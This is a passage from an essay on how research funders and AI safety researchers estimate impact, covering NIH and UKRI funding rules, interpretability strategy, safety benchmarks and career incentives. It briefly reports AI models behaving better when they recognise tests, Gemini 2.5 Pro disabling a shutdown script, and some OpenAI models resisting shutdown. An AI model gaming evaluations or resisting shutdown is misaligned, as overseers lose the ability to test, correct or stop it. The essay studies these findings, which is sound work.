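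NIH could influence more of a researcher's career because many American biomedical scientists depend on its grants. Its 2026 request for new indicators of impact, which was open for comments until 19 August, covered seven areas: replication, data and software sharing, mentoring, teamwork, high-risk basic research, commercial use, and public benefit. NIH also invited comments on unintended consequences.

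People could game the new indicators too. If NIH counts replications, a laboratory can repeat cheap experiments whose results nobody doubts. If it counts shared datasets, a team can divide one dataset into five. Mentors who earn credit for students' later jobs may avoid students who seem likely to struggle. High-risk research is especially difficult to reward, because a researcher can describe a routine project as daring, and when a project fails, reviewers can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the researcher was unlucky.

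Gaming does less harm, though, when people have to do more useful work to score well. If a laboratory replicates an uncertain finding that doctors are about to rely on, the work is valuable even if the laboratory did it only for the credit. NIH could choose which findings qualify and check a random sample of the work instead of counting all of it. This would cost more than counting, and the people choosing the findings would have to judge their importance.

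### Funders that test their own rules

Governments have started to pay for research on how they fund science. The UK Metascience Unit, which ran the competition for novelty indicators, also commissioned a study of how much of a project's cost the government should cover. UKRI, the main public funder of research in the UK, generally pays 80%, and universities pay the rest.

With a budget of £80 million, UKRI can support £100 million of research if it pays 80% of the full economic cost. It could support only £80 million if it paid the full cost, and £133 million if it paid 60%. At 60%, universities would have to contribute the other £53 million, and some would probably stop applying. RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026) concludes that a lower rate could deter smaller universities, while a higher one could increase competition and concentrate grants in fewer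 institutions. Leading universities would probably change little, because grants also bring them prestige and help their researchers' careers.

RAND's researchers based this on a review of existing evidence, consultations with officials and universities, and a theoretical model. They call the findings exploratory because they lacked the data to estimate how universities would respond. UKRI could learn more by randomly assigning different rates to otherwise similar funding calls and comparing who applied. The US National Science Foundation's Office of Metascience also announced experiments in 2026.

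Experiments on funding rules need to be large if the effects are as small as Myers and Tham's survey suggests. If a slightly longer grant raised the share of researchers taking on riskier projects from 20% to 22%, a funder would need about 6,500 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the median grant of $300,000, the 13,000 grants would cost $3.9 billion. That expense helps explain why Myers and Tham used hypothetical grants.

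A large funder may be spending that money anyway, in which case the experiment costs only the difference between the two kinds of grant, plus the measurement. The funder could also test a bigger change, such as doubling the length of a grant. If that raised the share of risky projects from 20% to 25%, about 1,100 grants in each group would be enough. To test grant length, a funder has to randomise the length among the winners, which a partial lottery doesn't do.

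The funder must also decide what to measure before it starts. It can count applications within months and publications within a few years, but benefits outside academia may take decades to appear. If it judges longer grants by papers published in the first three years, it may reject them for letting people work more slowly.

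## Estimating which AI safety research reduces risk

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act on goals nobody intended. Some run experiments on today's chatbots, while others prepare for future systems that they think could kill very large numbers of people.

### Why its impact is hard to estimate

The researchers who tested dexamethasone could count deaths, but AI safety researchers can rarely count the disasters they prevent. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. That would be extremely valuable, but there is a 99% chance that the outcome would have been the same without the project. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether the project prevented one.

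The results may also be useful for only a short time. A method for checking whether a system is dangerous has to be ready before the system is released, so a four-year project is of little use if the system is released in three. But a method developed too early may not suit the systems that companies eventually build. AI researchers at Google DeepMind give an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Many of today's AI models reason in words that people can read, but future ones might reason in strings of numbers. The researchers think detecting deception in such models is extremely important, but they know too little about what the models will look like to study the problem productively now.

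Safety research can also do harm. A capabilities externality is the extent to which work meant to make AI safer also makes AI systems more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, and the company can spend the extra revenue on building a more powerful model. Suppose the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but makes dangerous systems arrive a year sooner. If other safety researchers would have used that year to lower the chance by 2 points, the technique has raised the risk by 1 point overall.

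Safety research can increase risk even if it doesn't make AI systems more capable. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, and its new system has a 10% chance. Research that reduces this to 4% leads the company to release the system, so the risk from it rises from zero to 4%. The research still helps if a less careful company would otherwise have released a similar system at 10%. A funder therefore can't tell whether the research reduces risk without predicting what several companies will do.

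### Theories of impact

Since researchers can't observe the final outcome, many write down a theory of impact, the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to the outcome they want. They then name the step most likely to fail and choose an intermediate result that would show progress on it.

For example, some AI models recognise when somebody is testing them and behave better than usual. A project to prevent this might have the following theory of impact:

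1. The researchers find a way to stop a current model from behaving differently in tests.
2. The method still works on later, more capable models.
3. Developers use it when they test those models before release.
4. The tests reveal dangerous behaviour that would otherwise have stayed hidden.
5. The developer fixes the model or decides not to release it.

The second step looks like the weakest, because later models may recognise tests from clues that the method doesn't affect. A good intermediate result would be for the method to work, unadjusted, on a model released after the researchers had finished developing the method. Success on the original model would support only the first step. Someone who thinks the fifth step is weaker, because companies face pressure to release products, should probably spend less time on experiments and more on getting developers to commit in advance to what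 they will do if a test goes badly.

A funder could estimate the probabilities of each step and multiply them, as for any other project. But few of these steps have happened often enough to check the estimates against a track record.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why a research team changed what it works on. The team does mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, so that people could look inside one and check whether it was deceiving them, but it has given up that goal.

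The team starts from a theory of how its work could help the arrival of AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) go well. It picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. It then looks for a proxy task, a measure of progress towards that goal that it can use on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would make the team more confident of reaching the North Star.

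The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. This technique breaks the activity inside a model into many simpler components, and researchers hope that each corresponds to a concept people can recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on it and judged its progress largely by how accurately it could reconstruct the model's activity from a small number of components. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew what level of accuracy would make them useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

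The team learned more once it tried to use sparse autoencoders for specific tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also expected detectors built from autoencoders to be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but they mostly weren't. It then cut back its work on the technique.

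Another reason was a success at Anthropic, a rival AI company. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend), the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

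This required none of the deep understanding that the field had been pursuing. But subtracting the difference might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but lists it as something researchers should check. The case is also a single success, picked because it illustrates the argument well. The autoencoder results are better evidence for the change, since they contradicted the team's prediction and counted against work it had spent much of a year on.

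A proxy task can also test an explanation. The team wanted to know why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. From the model's written reasoning, they guessed that conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. If so, telling it that the shutdown took priority should make it comply. When they did, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

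### Objections to the change

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing projects this way steers people away from major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of impact for their work in advance. Flexner and Polanyi made much the same argument about science in general. The team concedes that curiosity-driven research may produce more of the most important insights, and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it. The team's own rule is to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a proxy task that confirms the idea is useful. The strength of this reply depends on how many people do each kind of research, which the team admits is hard to tell.

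*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the field's original goal. It mainly argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, whereas people who understand why a fix works have a better idea of which changes would break it. The author also thinks the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple model behaviour. The author's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

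However, the team did this by training new models that are easier to interpret, and hasn't shown that the same can be done for existing ones. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest measures the author knows of. A commenter replied that a full understanding is probably impossible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can keep in mind.

A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that if researchers have to beat methods that need fewer resources on a measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding. The DeepMind team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to its proxy tasks. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score and still miss any serious attempt at deception.

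Much of this disagreement is about the second step in the example above, whether methods that work on today's models will work on later ones. Researchers could get some evidence now by applying methods that worked on 2024 models, unchanged, to 2026 models. If simple fixes usually fail after two years, the case for deeper understanding is stronger.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Many proxy tasks are benchmarks, or standard tests. If a model's score on a safety benchmark goes up, the reason may be that it has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often this is likely to happen. They proceeded as follows:

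1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine these into one capability score for each model. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

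The table shows some of the results. For comparison, two general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
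| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safety rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

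Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on one of these benchmarks and present it as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so those problems seemed likely to get worse without work aimed at them.

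The way a benchmark calculates its score can be enough to mix the two. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It equals

calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers at each confidence level that are correct. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 95% of them right is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05, which looks much better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and Brier scores, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error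 alone.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since one that scored models at random would also have a correlation with capability close to zero. A high correlation suggests that companies will probably improve the property anyway, so a safety project aimed at it has less counterfactual impact. The property can still be important, because a model that spreads fewer falsehoods may be safer. The correlations come from models available by 2024 and may be different for current ones.

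In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to examine how their scores relate to harm. They found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks defined in advance, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. In 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude reply and instructions for a weapon equally if both fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

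A failure rate also doesn't measure how often dangerous situations come up. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. If the first gets one such request per 1,000 conversations and the second gets one per 10,000, the first gives 20 harmful answers per million conversations and the second gives two. Halving the first chatbot's failure rate would prevent ten times as many harmful answers as halving the second's, though the benchmark would show the same improvement.

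### Putting numbers on programmes and careers

A few people have tried to estimate the value of AI safety work directly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models that compare training programmes and events by how many quality-adjusted research years they produce. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to trick. The models weight other work by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. If a student's hour counts for half of a scientist's and her topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness, a year of her work is one quality-adjusted year. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of these years with it minus the expected number without it.

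By this measure, a university student group that cost $350,000 was worth 50 units, or about 140 per $1 million. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference cost $110,000 and was worth 360 units, or about 3,300 per $1 million. These model estimates depend on guesses about how many people would change their research because of each programme.

One assumption is that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because early researchers have more influence on a young field. A unit produced in eight years, when an undergraduate might be finishing a doctorate, then counts as 0.8⁸, or 0.17. Someone could instead assume that research gains 20% in value each year, because researchers will have more advanced models to study. The same unit would then count as 1.2⁸, or 4.3, which is 26 times as much. If all of the student group's benefit came eight years later, this change alone would raise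 the group's estimate from 140 to about 3,600 units per $1 million, slightly above the workshop's original figure.

Research years measure how much work people do, but someone still has to judge whether that work makes a catastrophe less likely. The same is true of counts of new researchers, such as Holton's (2024) in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. The camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Using surveys and participants' later careers, Holton estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. By comparison, another funder's grants for independent AI safety training cost about $53,000 per year of training.

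The result depends mostly on the 5–10% estimate, which is uncertain because participants can't know for sure what they would have done without the camp. The figures imply a cost of roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so if the true share were 1%, each new researcher would cost $120,000 to $150,000, and the camp would look much worse than the grants. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two directors of the firm that did it are former participants, although Holton carried out the investigation independently.

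In 2026, an American undergraduate published a model of the expected value of a career in AI safety. It multiplies the reduction in catastrophe risk from one more researcher by the number of people at stake, including future generations, then converts the result into an equally beneficial donation to effective global health charities. The model assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, that each doubling of total safety research lowers this risk by a twentieth, and that there is a 30% chance nobody equally good would otherwise do the job. It estimates that such a career does as much good as donating about $5 million a year.

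The author had attributed the 0.75% to a group of forecasters, but one of them pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. The model's result is proportional to this number, so correcting it would raise the result to about $170 million a year. The author now stands by the model only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other inputs are probably wrong too.

The model also assumes that safety research never increases risk. If there is a 40% chance that more research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the expected benefit falls to a fifth of the original (60% minus 40%), from $5 million to $1 million. At 50% the expected benefit is zero, and above that the career does harm on average. Nobody has measured this probability, or how much doubling the amount of research lowers the risk.

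### Can cheap experiments replace prediction?

If testing an idea cost almost nothing, researchers could try everything instead of predicting what will work. Suppose one idea in 50 works, so that testing 100 ideas gives an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. At $100,000 per test, this would cost $10 million, and knowing which ideas to try first could save a lot of money. If AI agents could run each test for $100, the search would cost $10,000 and a prediction would save very little.

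AI agents can already do some alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers on one problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

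The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best of these also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. If the original score had been 60 out of 100, the final scores would be 94 and 68.

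Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But Anthropic credits the agents' result to repeated testing. If the human ideas were tested fewer times, some of the gap between the agents' results and the human ones comes from the extra feedback, and people might have done better with the same number of attempts.

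Trying every idea works only if the benchmark is reliable. Suppose two ideas in 100 work, and the benchmark wrongly passes 5% of the others. About five useless ideas will pass along with the two good ones. A second, independent test with the same error rate would usually remove all five, so it matters that Chen and colleagues used tests the agents hadn't seen. But a second test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first. If a training method only made a model better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, the model could pass all of them and behave as badly as before in real use.

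Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model more capable than its testers is hiding its intentions. Even if agents proposed many solutions to that problem, someone would still have to predict which were worth pursuing. Someone also has to predict which failures are likely to lead to a catastrophe, because fixing all ten would do little good if a different failure caused it.

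## What AI safety researchers are rewarded for

Even if AI agents run many of the experiments, people still decide which safety problems to work on, and most of them need to find their next job or grant. The table summarises what people in the field say about three settings, though some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

| Setting | What earns the next job or grant | What this is said to favour | What it is said to neglect |
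|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Papers at machine-learning conferences | Problems that are quick to solve on current systems | Problems that nobody knows how to measure |
| AI companies | Work that helps the company | Safety work that also improves products | Harms that customers don't notice, and unflattering findings |
| Independent work | The good opinion of a few funders and well-known researchers | Fast work on questions the community already cares about | Criticism from outsiders |

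### The dispute over universities

A commenter on the EA Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the need to publish leads academics to study what they can do with current systems and pick subproblems they can solve quickly, instead of trying to understand the core difficulties. A doctoral student who needs four papers in four years can't spend three years on one problem, even if solving it would be worth more than the four papers together. The commenter also expects future AI systems to be quite different from current ones, so that work on current ones won't help much.

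The post defends academia. To publish a paper, researchers have to state a concrete problem and offer a solution that strangers can check, and the post's author thinks AI safety badly needs this feedback. The author accepts that some academics will chase easy subproblems, but thinks that is better than being unable to measure progress.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone understands the problem well enough to divide it into parts. Another commenter suspects that anyone who could simplify it without losing what matters would already have solved the hardest part. If so, thousands of new academics would mostly solve the wrong subproblems.

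Both sides use interpretability as an example. One commenter credits much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability to Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The post's author replies that academics developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Neither example is much evidence about universities in general, and the rest of the discussion is opinion. A better test would compare what the same researchers study before and after they get tenure. If publication pressure is the problem, many of them should take on longer projects after tenure.

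Money alone may not change what academics study. A commenter predicts that a university with a new professorship in AI safety would spend the money on whatever its professors already planned to do, and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. This fits Myers's finding that few scientists apply for grants far from their existing work.

### How much have academics contributed?

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, estimated how much academics help with AI safety without aiming to. For example, a researcher who stops random noise from confusing an image classifier may also be making future systems safer. Leech's method has four steps:

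1. Count the academic computer scientists who work on AI. He estimates 84,000 to 103,000.
2. Estimate the share of their work that helps with controlling AGI.
3. Discount this work by 80%, because people who aren't trying to solve a problem contribute less to solving it.
4. Compare the result with the number of people who work on the problem deliberately. One review of the field in 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

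For the second step, he uses

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the share of capabilities research that also makes current systems safer, and SL is the share of work on current safety that also helps with future systems.

With invented values of 80% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 of 90,000 academics. After the discount they count as 108 people, about as many as work on the problem deliberately. Leech concludes that the academic contribution is at least of the same order of magnitude as the deliberate work, though he has little confidence in the exact figures.

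The result is proportional to SL, which nobody has measured. If SL were 1% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 108 people to 11. Leech acknowledges that the true value could be near zero if future systems pose a separate kind of problem. He counts people because he had no measure of how much each person achieves.

One critic thinks AI alignment needs focused attention, and estimates that the deliberate group accounts for about 70% of the total value. With the invented numbers above, this would imply a discount of 91%. Leech lists nine academic contributions from two decades, and the critic names two from the deliberate group in a single year that he considers more significant. Leech replies that the nine are just the ones he happened to know.

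Leech compared people who were trying to solve the problem with people who weren't, so his estimate doesn't settle whether universities are a good place to do safety research. About a third of the deliberate work took place at universities, and he counted it only in the deliberate group to avoid counting it twice.

Researchers could improve on these guesses by tracing the earlier work behind the safety methods that AI companies use today, as Project Hindsight did for weapons. They would then record who employed each author and whether the author was thinking about advanced AI. The starting point would matter here too, because a study of methods in use today can't show what will help with later systems.

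### Directing researchers with benchmarks

If academics prefer problems they can measure, a funder could draw them to a neglected problem by paying someone to create a measure of it. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside recommend this in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*. Once a benchmark exists, anyone who beats the best previous score has a result to publish.

Their main example of success is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. In 2012, a system called AlexNet outperformed its rivals on ImageNet by so much that most of the field adopted its approach. A commenter in the dispute over academia wants safety researchers to create a similar test for alignment and leave academics to develop the methods that do well on it.

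Most new benchmarks will probably fail, because one flaw can be enough to stop people from using them. Hendrycks and Woodside list six things that matter: ease of use, the cost of running the benchmark, its connection to a real problem, whether that problem is tractable, how hard the score is to game, and whether new methods can improve it. If a new benchmark independently has a 70% chance of being good enough on each, it has about a 12% chance of being good enough on all six.

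They advise designers to report a single overall score, choose tasks that current models do badly on, and show that at least one method beats a simple baseline. Researchers should be able to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes a few thousand test examples. Even 3,000 may be too few, because with a score near 50% the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A one-point gain could then easily be luck unless both methods fail on mostly the same examples.

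Some of this advice makes benchmarks less suitable for the problems that academics are said to neglect. Hendrycks and Woodside warn against having people judge the answers, because it is slow and expensive and suggests that the designers don't know what good performance is. But researchers may not yet know how to score whether a model has honestly explained its plans, for example. A benchmark can draw researchers to a problem that was neglected because nobody had turned it into a well-defined task. It helps less when nobody understands the problem, and it can do harm if it measures the wrong thing, as many safety benchmarks may.

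Hendrycks has created several widely used benchmarks, so he has relevant experience, but famous successes don't show how much a typical benchmark changes what people study. Researchers could measure this by counting papers on a problem before and after its benchmark appeared, then comparing the change with similar problems that had no benchmark. This could still overstate the effect, because a designer who successfully follows Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to anticipate where the field is going will choose topics that were about to become popular anyway.

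### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

An academic's paper also has to get past reviewers, who may not have time to read it carefully. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) models how authors and reviewers at AI conferences might adapt to each other. The model covers AI research in general, including safety.

Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between checking a paper's claims carefully and relying on proxies, such as polished presentation or an automated score. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. The model deducts 0.1 for producing acceptance-oriented work and 0.2 for producing exploratory work. The table shows an author's expected value, which is the chance of acceptance minus the deduction.

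| Author's strategy | All reviewers are careful | All reviewers use proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

In the model, authors gain more from exploratory work when all reviewers are careful, but more from acceptance-oriented work once over a quarter of reviews rely on proxies. Another assumption is that acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload, so proxies save them more time. With the chosen numbers, reviewers prefer proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

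Authors and reviewers gradually move to whichever strategy rewards them more. The community almost always ends up with either exploratory authors and careful reviewers, or authors who aim for acceptance and reviewers who rely on proxies. Which outcome it reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. In either case, no author or reviewer gains by being the only one to switch strategies.

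Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6. Each submission is then worth 0.65 on average in the careful community and 0.39 in the other, a loss of 40%. Both communities accept 65% of submissions, so counting publications would not reveal the loss. But the loss depends entirely on the assumed values. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, authors and reviewers would behave the same way, but the second community would do better, averaging 0.78 per submission.

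A community with bad habits is hard to reform. If the conference relied on audits alone, it would have to pay for careful outside reviews of more than 75% of submissions to be sure of recovering. It could instead reward careful reviewers, and stop once enough authors and reviewers had switched for the new habits to last.

AI tools that speed up writing could destroy even a community with careful reviewers. If acceptance-oriented authors could submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, their expected payoff under careful review would be 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory author.

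All of these results are simulated, and Liu and colleagues say they aren't forecasting what will happen at any particular conference. They cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that other AI systems had fabricated without running any experiments. They also report that ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. But nobody has measured how strongly authors and reviewers influence each other in the way the model requires.

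The assumption that careful reviewers favour exploratory work is also doubtful. Evaluators in Boudreau's experiment gave lower scores to highly novel grant proposals. If careful reviewers accepted 55% of each kind of paper, acceptance-oriented work would earn 0.45 and exploratory work 0.35, so careful reviewing would not be enough to protect exploration.

A conference could test part of the model by randomly giving some reviewers half the usual number of papers, then checking whether they found more errors and were kinder to unconventional work. NeurIPS has already shown that conferences can run experiments on their own reviewing.

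### Commercial incentives at AI companies

A safety researcher at an AI company may not need to publish papers, but presumably gets promotions and computing power more easily if the work helps the company. Training a model to follow instructions helps the company, whereas a study showing that users become dependent on a chatbot could reduce sales.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the best data on whether this affects what companies study, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers written between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities, and used a language model to sort them by topic. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

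Strauss and colleagues also searched all of the companies' and universities' generative AI papers for keywords about risks that arise once people use a product. Papers that matched made up 4% of the companies' total and 6% of the universities'. The table gives the shares for some of these topics, calculated from their counts.

| Topic | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
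| Factual and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medical settings | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Some of this is consistent with commercial incentives. Companies published at twice the universities' rate on factual errors, which customers notice, but at a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. However, the companies' share for misinformation comes from only about eight papers, and universities neglected persuasion and addiction as much as companies did, even though universities have no product to protect.

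Researchers' beliefs could also explain the pattern. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to the influence of people worried about human extinction, who see the model itself as the main source of danger. Someone who shares that worry may think companies are right to prioritize alignment over misinformation. Researchers could separate the effects of beliefs from those of commercial incentives by checking whether people change topics when they move between universities and companies.

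The best argument against worrying about commercial incentives is that companies need safe products. Leech expects the economic incentive to solve control problems to grow as systems become more capable, and companies can spend far more on these problems than universities can. Safety and reliability already account for 16% of companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities'. Companies also publish some findings that reflect badly on their own models, such as Anthropic's work on sycophancy.

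However, the incentive applies only to failures that customers, courts or regulators would notice. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm would sell as well as a safe one.

Published papers may also give a misleading picture of what companies find. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts for unflattering implications. He says this affects which projects people start, because they don't want to spend months on something they can't publish. A former OpenAI researcher says the bar is much lower for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but thinks this would be harder now.

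This is testimony from very few people about one company. If they are right, the effect on the public record could be large. Suppose half of a company's studies are flattering to its products, and it publishes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Then 75% of its published studies will be flattering. A company could let outsiders check for this by registering every safety study at its start, as medical researchers do with trials, and giving an auditor the list. Records of promotions and computing budgets would show whether work that helps products gets more support.

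### Independent researchers and their funders

Researchers who want to avoid both the companies' constraints and the universities' slowness often work independently or at small nonprofits. Many publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in AI. Researchers who don't need to publish papers can, in principle, spend a year on a question that has no benchmark.

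Much of the money for AI safety research comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. The same donors fund many of the programmes that train new researchers.

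Having few funders makes it harder to get support for an unusual idea. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of liking the idea. With ten funders who decide independently, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one supporter. With two, it has a 36% chance. If all the funders take advice from the same people, the chance is close to 20% however many funders there are.

Outside criticism is also scarce. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Academics mostly read papers that are at least available as preprints, according to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI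 Safety*, so the people most likely to find a mistake in a forum post may never see it. The author does the work of writing a proper paper, while much of the benefit goes to strangers, so researchers will probably write too few papers even if each judges the effort correctly.

Some outsiders say they can see the effects. Researchers who study language models at universities complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Hendrycks calls the surge of interest in the field misguided and blames it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. These are the opinions of people who compete with the newcomers for attention or prefer other approaches, and Transformer gives no data on how often reinvention happens.

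Such data would be fairly easy to collect. Reviewers from outside the community could check a random sample of forum posts and conference papers for errors and results that someone had already published. The posts would need reformatting first, so that reviewers couldn't tell which were which. One could measure funders' influence by checking whether independent researchers change topics after a large funder changes its priorities, and whether researchers with other sources of income change topics less.

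The training programmes could test how they affect careers. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, so it must turn away many applicants who are about as good as those it accepts. If MATS chose among borderline applicants by lottery and followed both those accepted and those rejected for five years, it could learn whether its training changes what people work on and who employs them.
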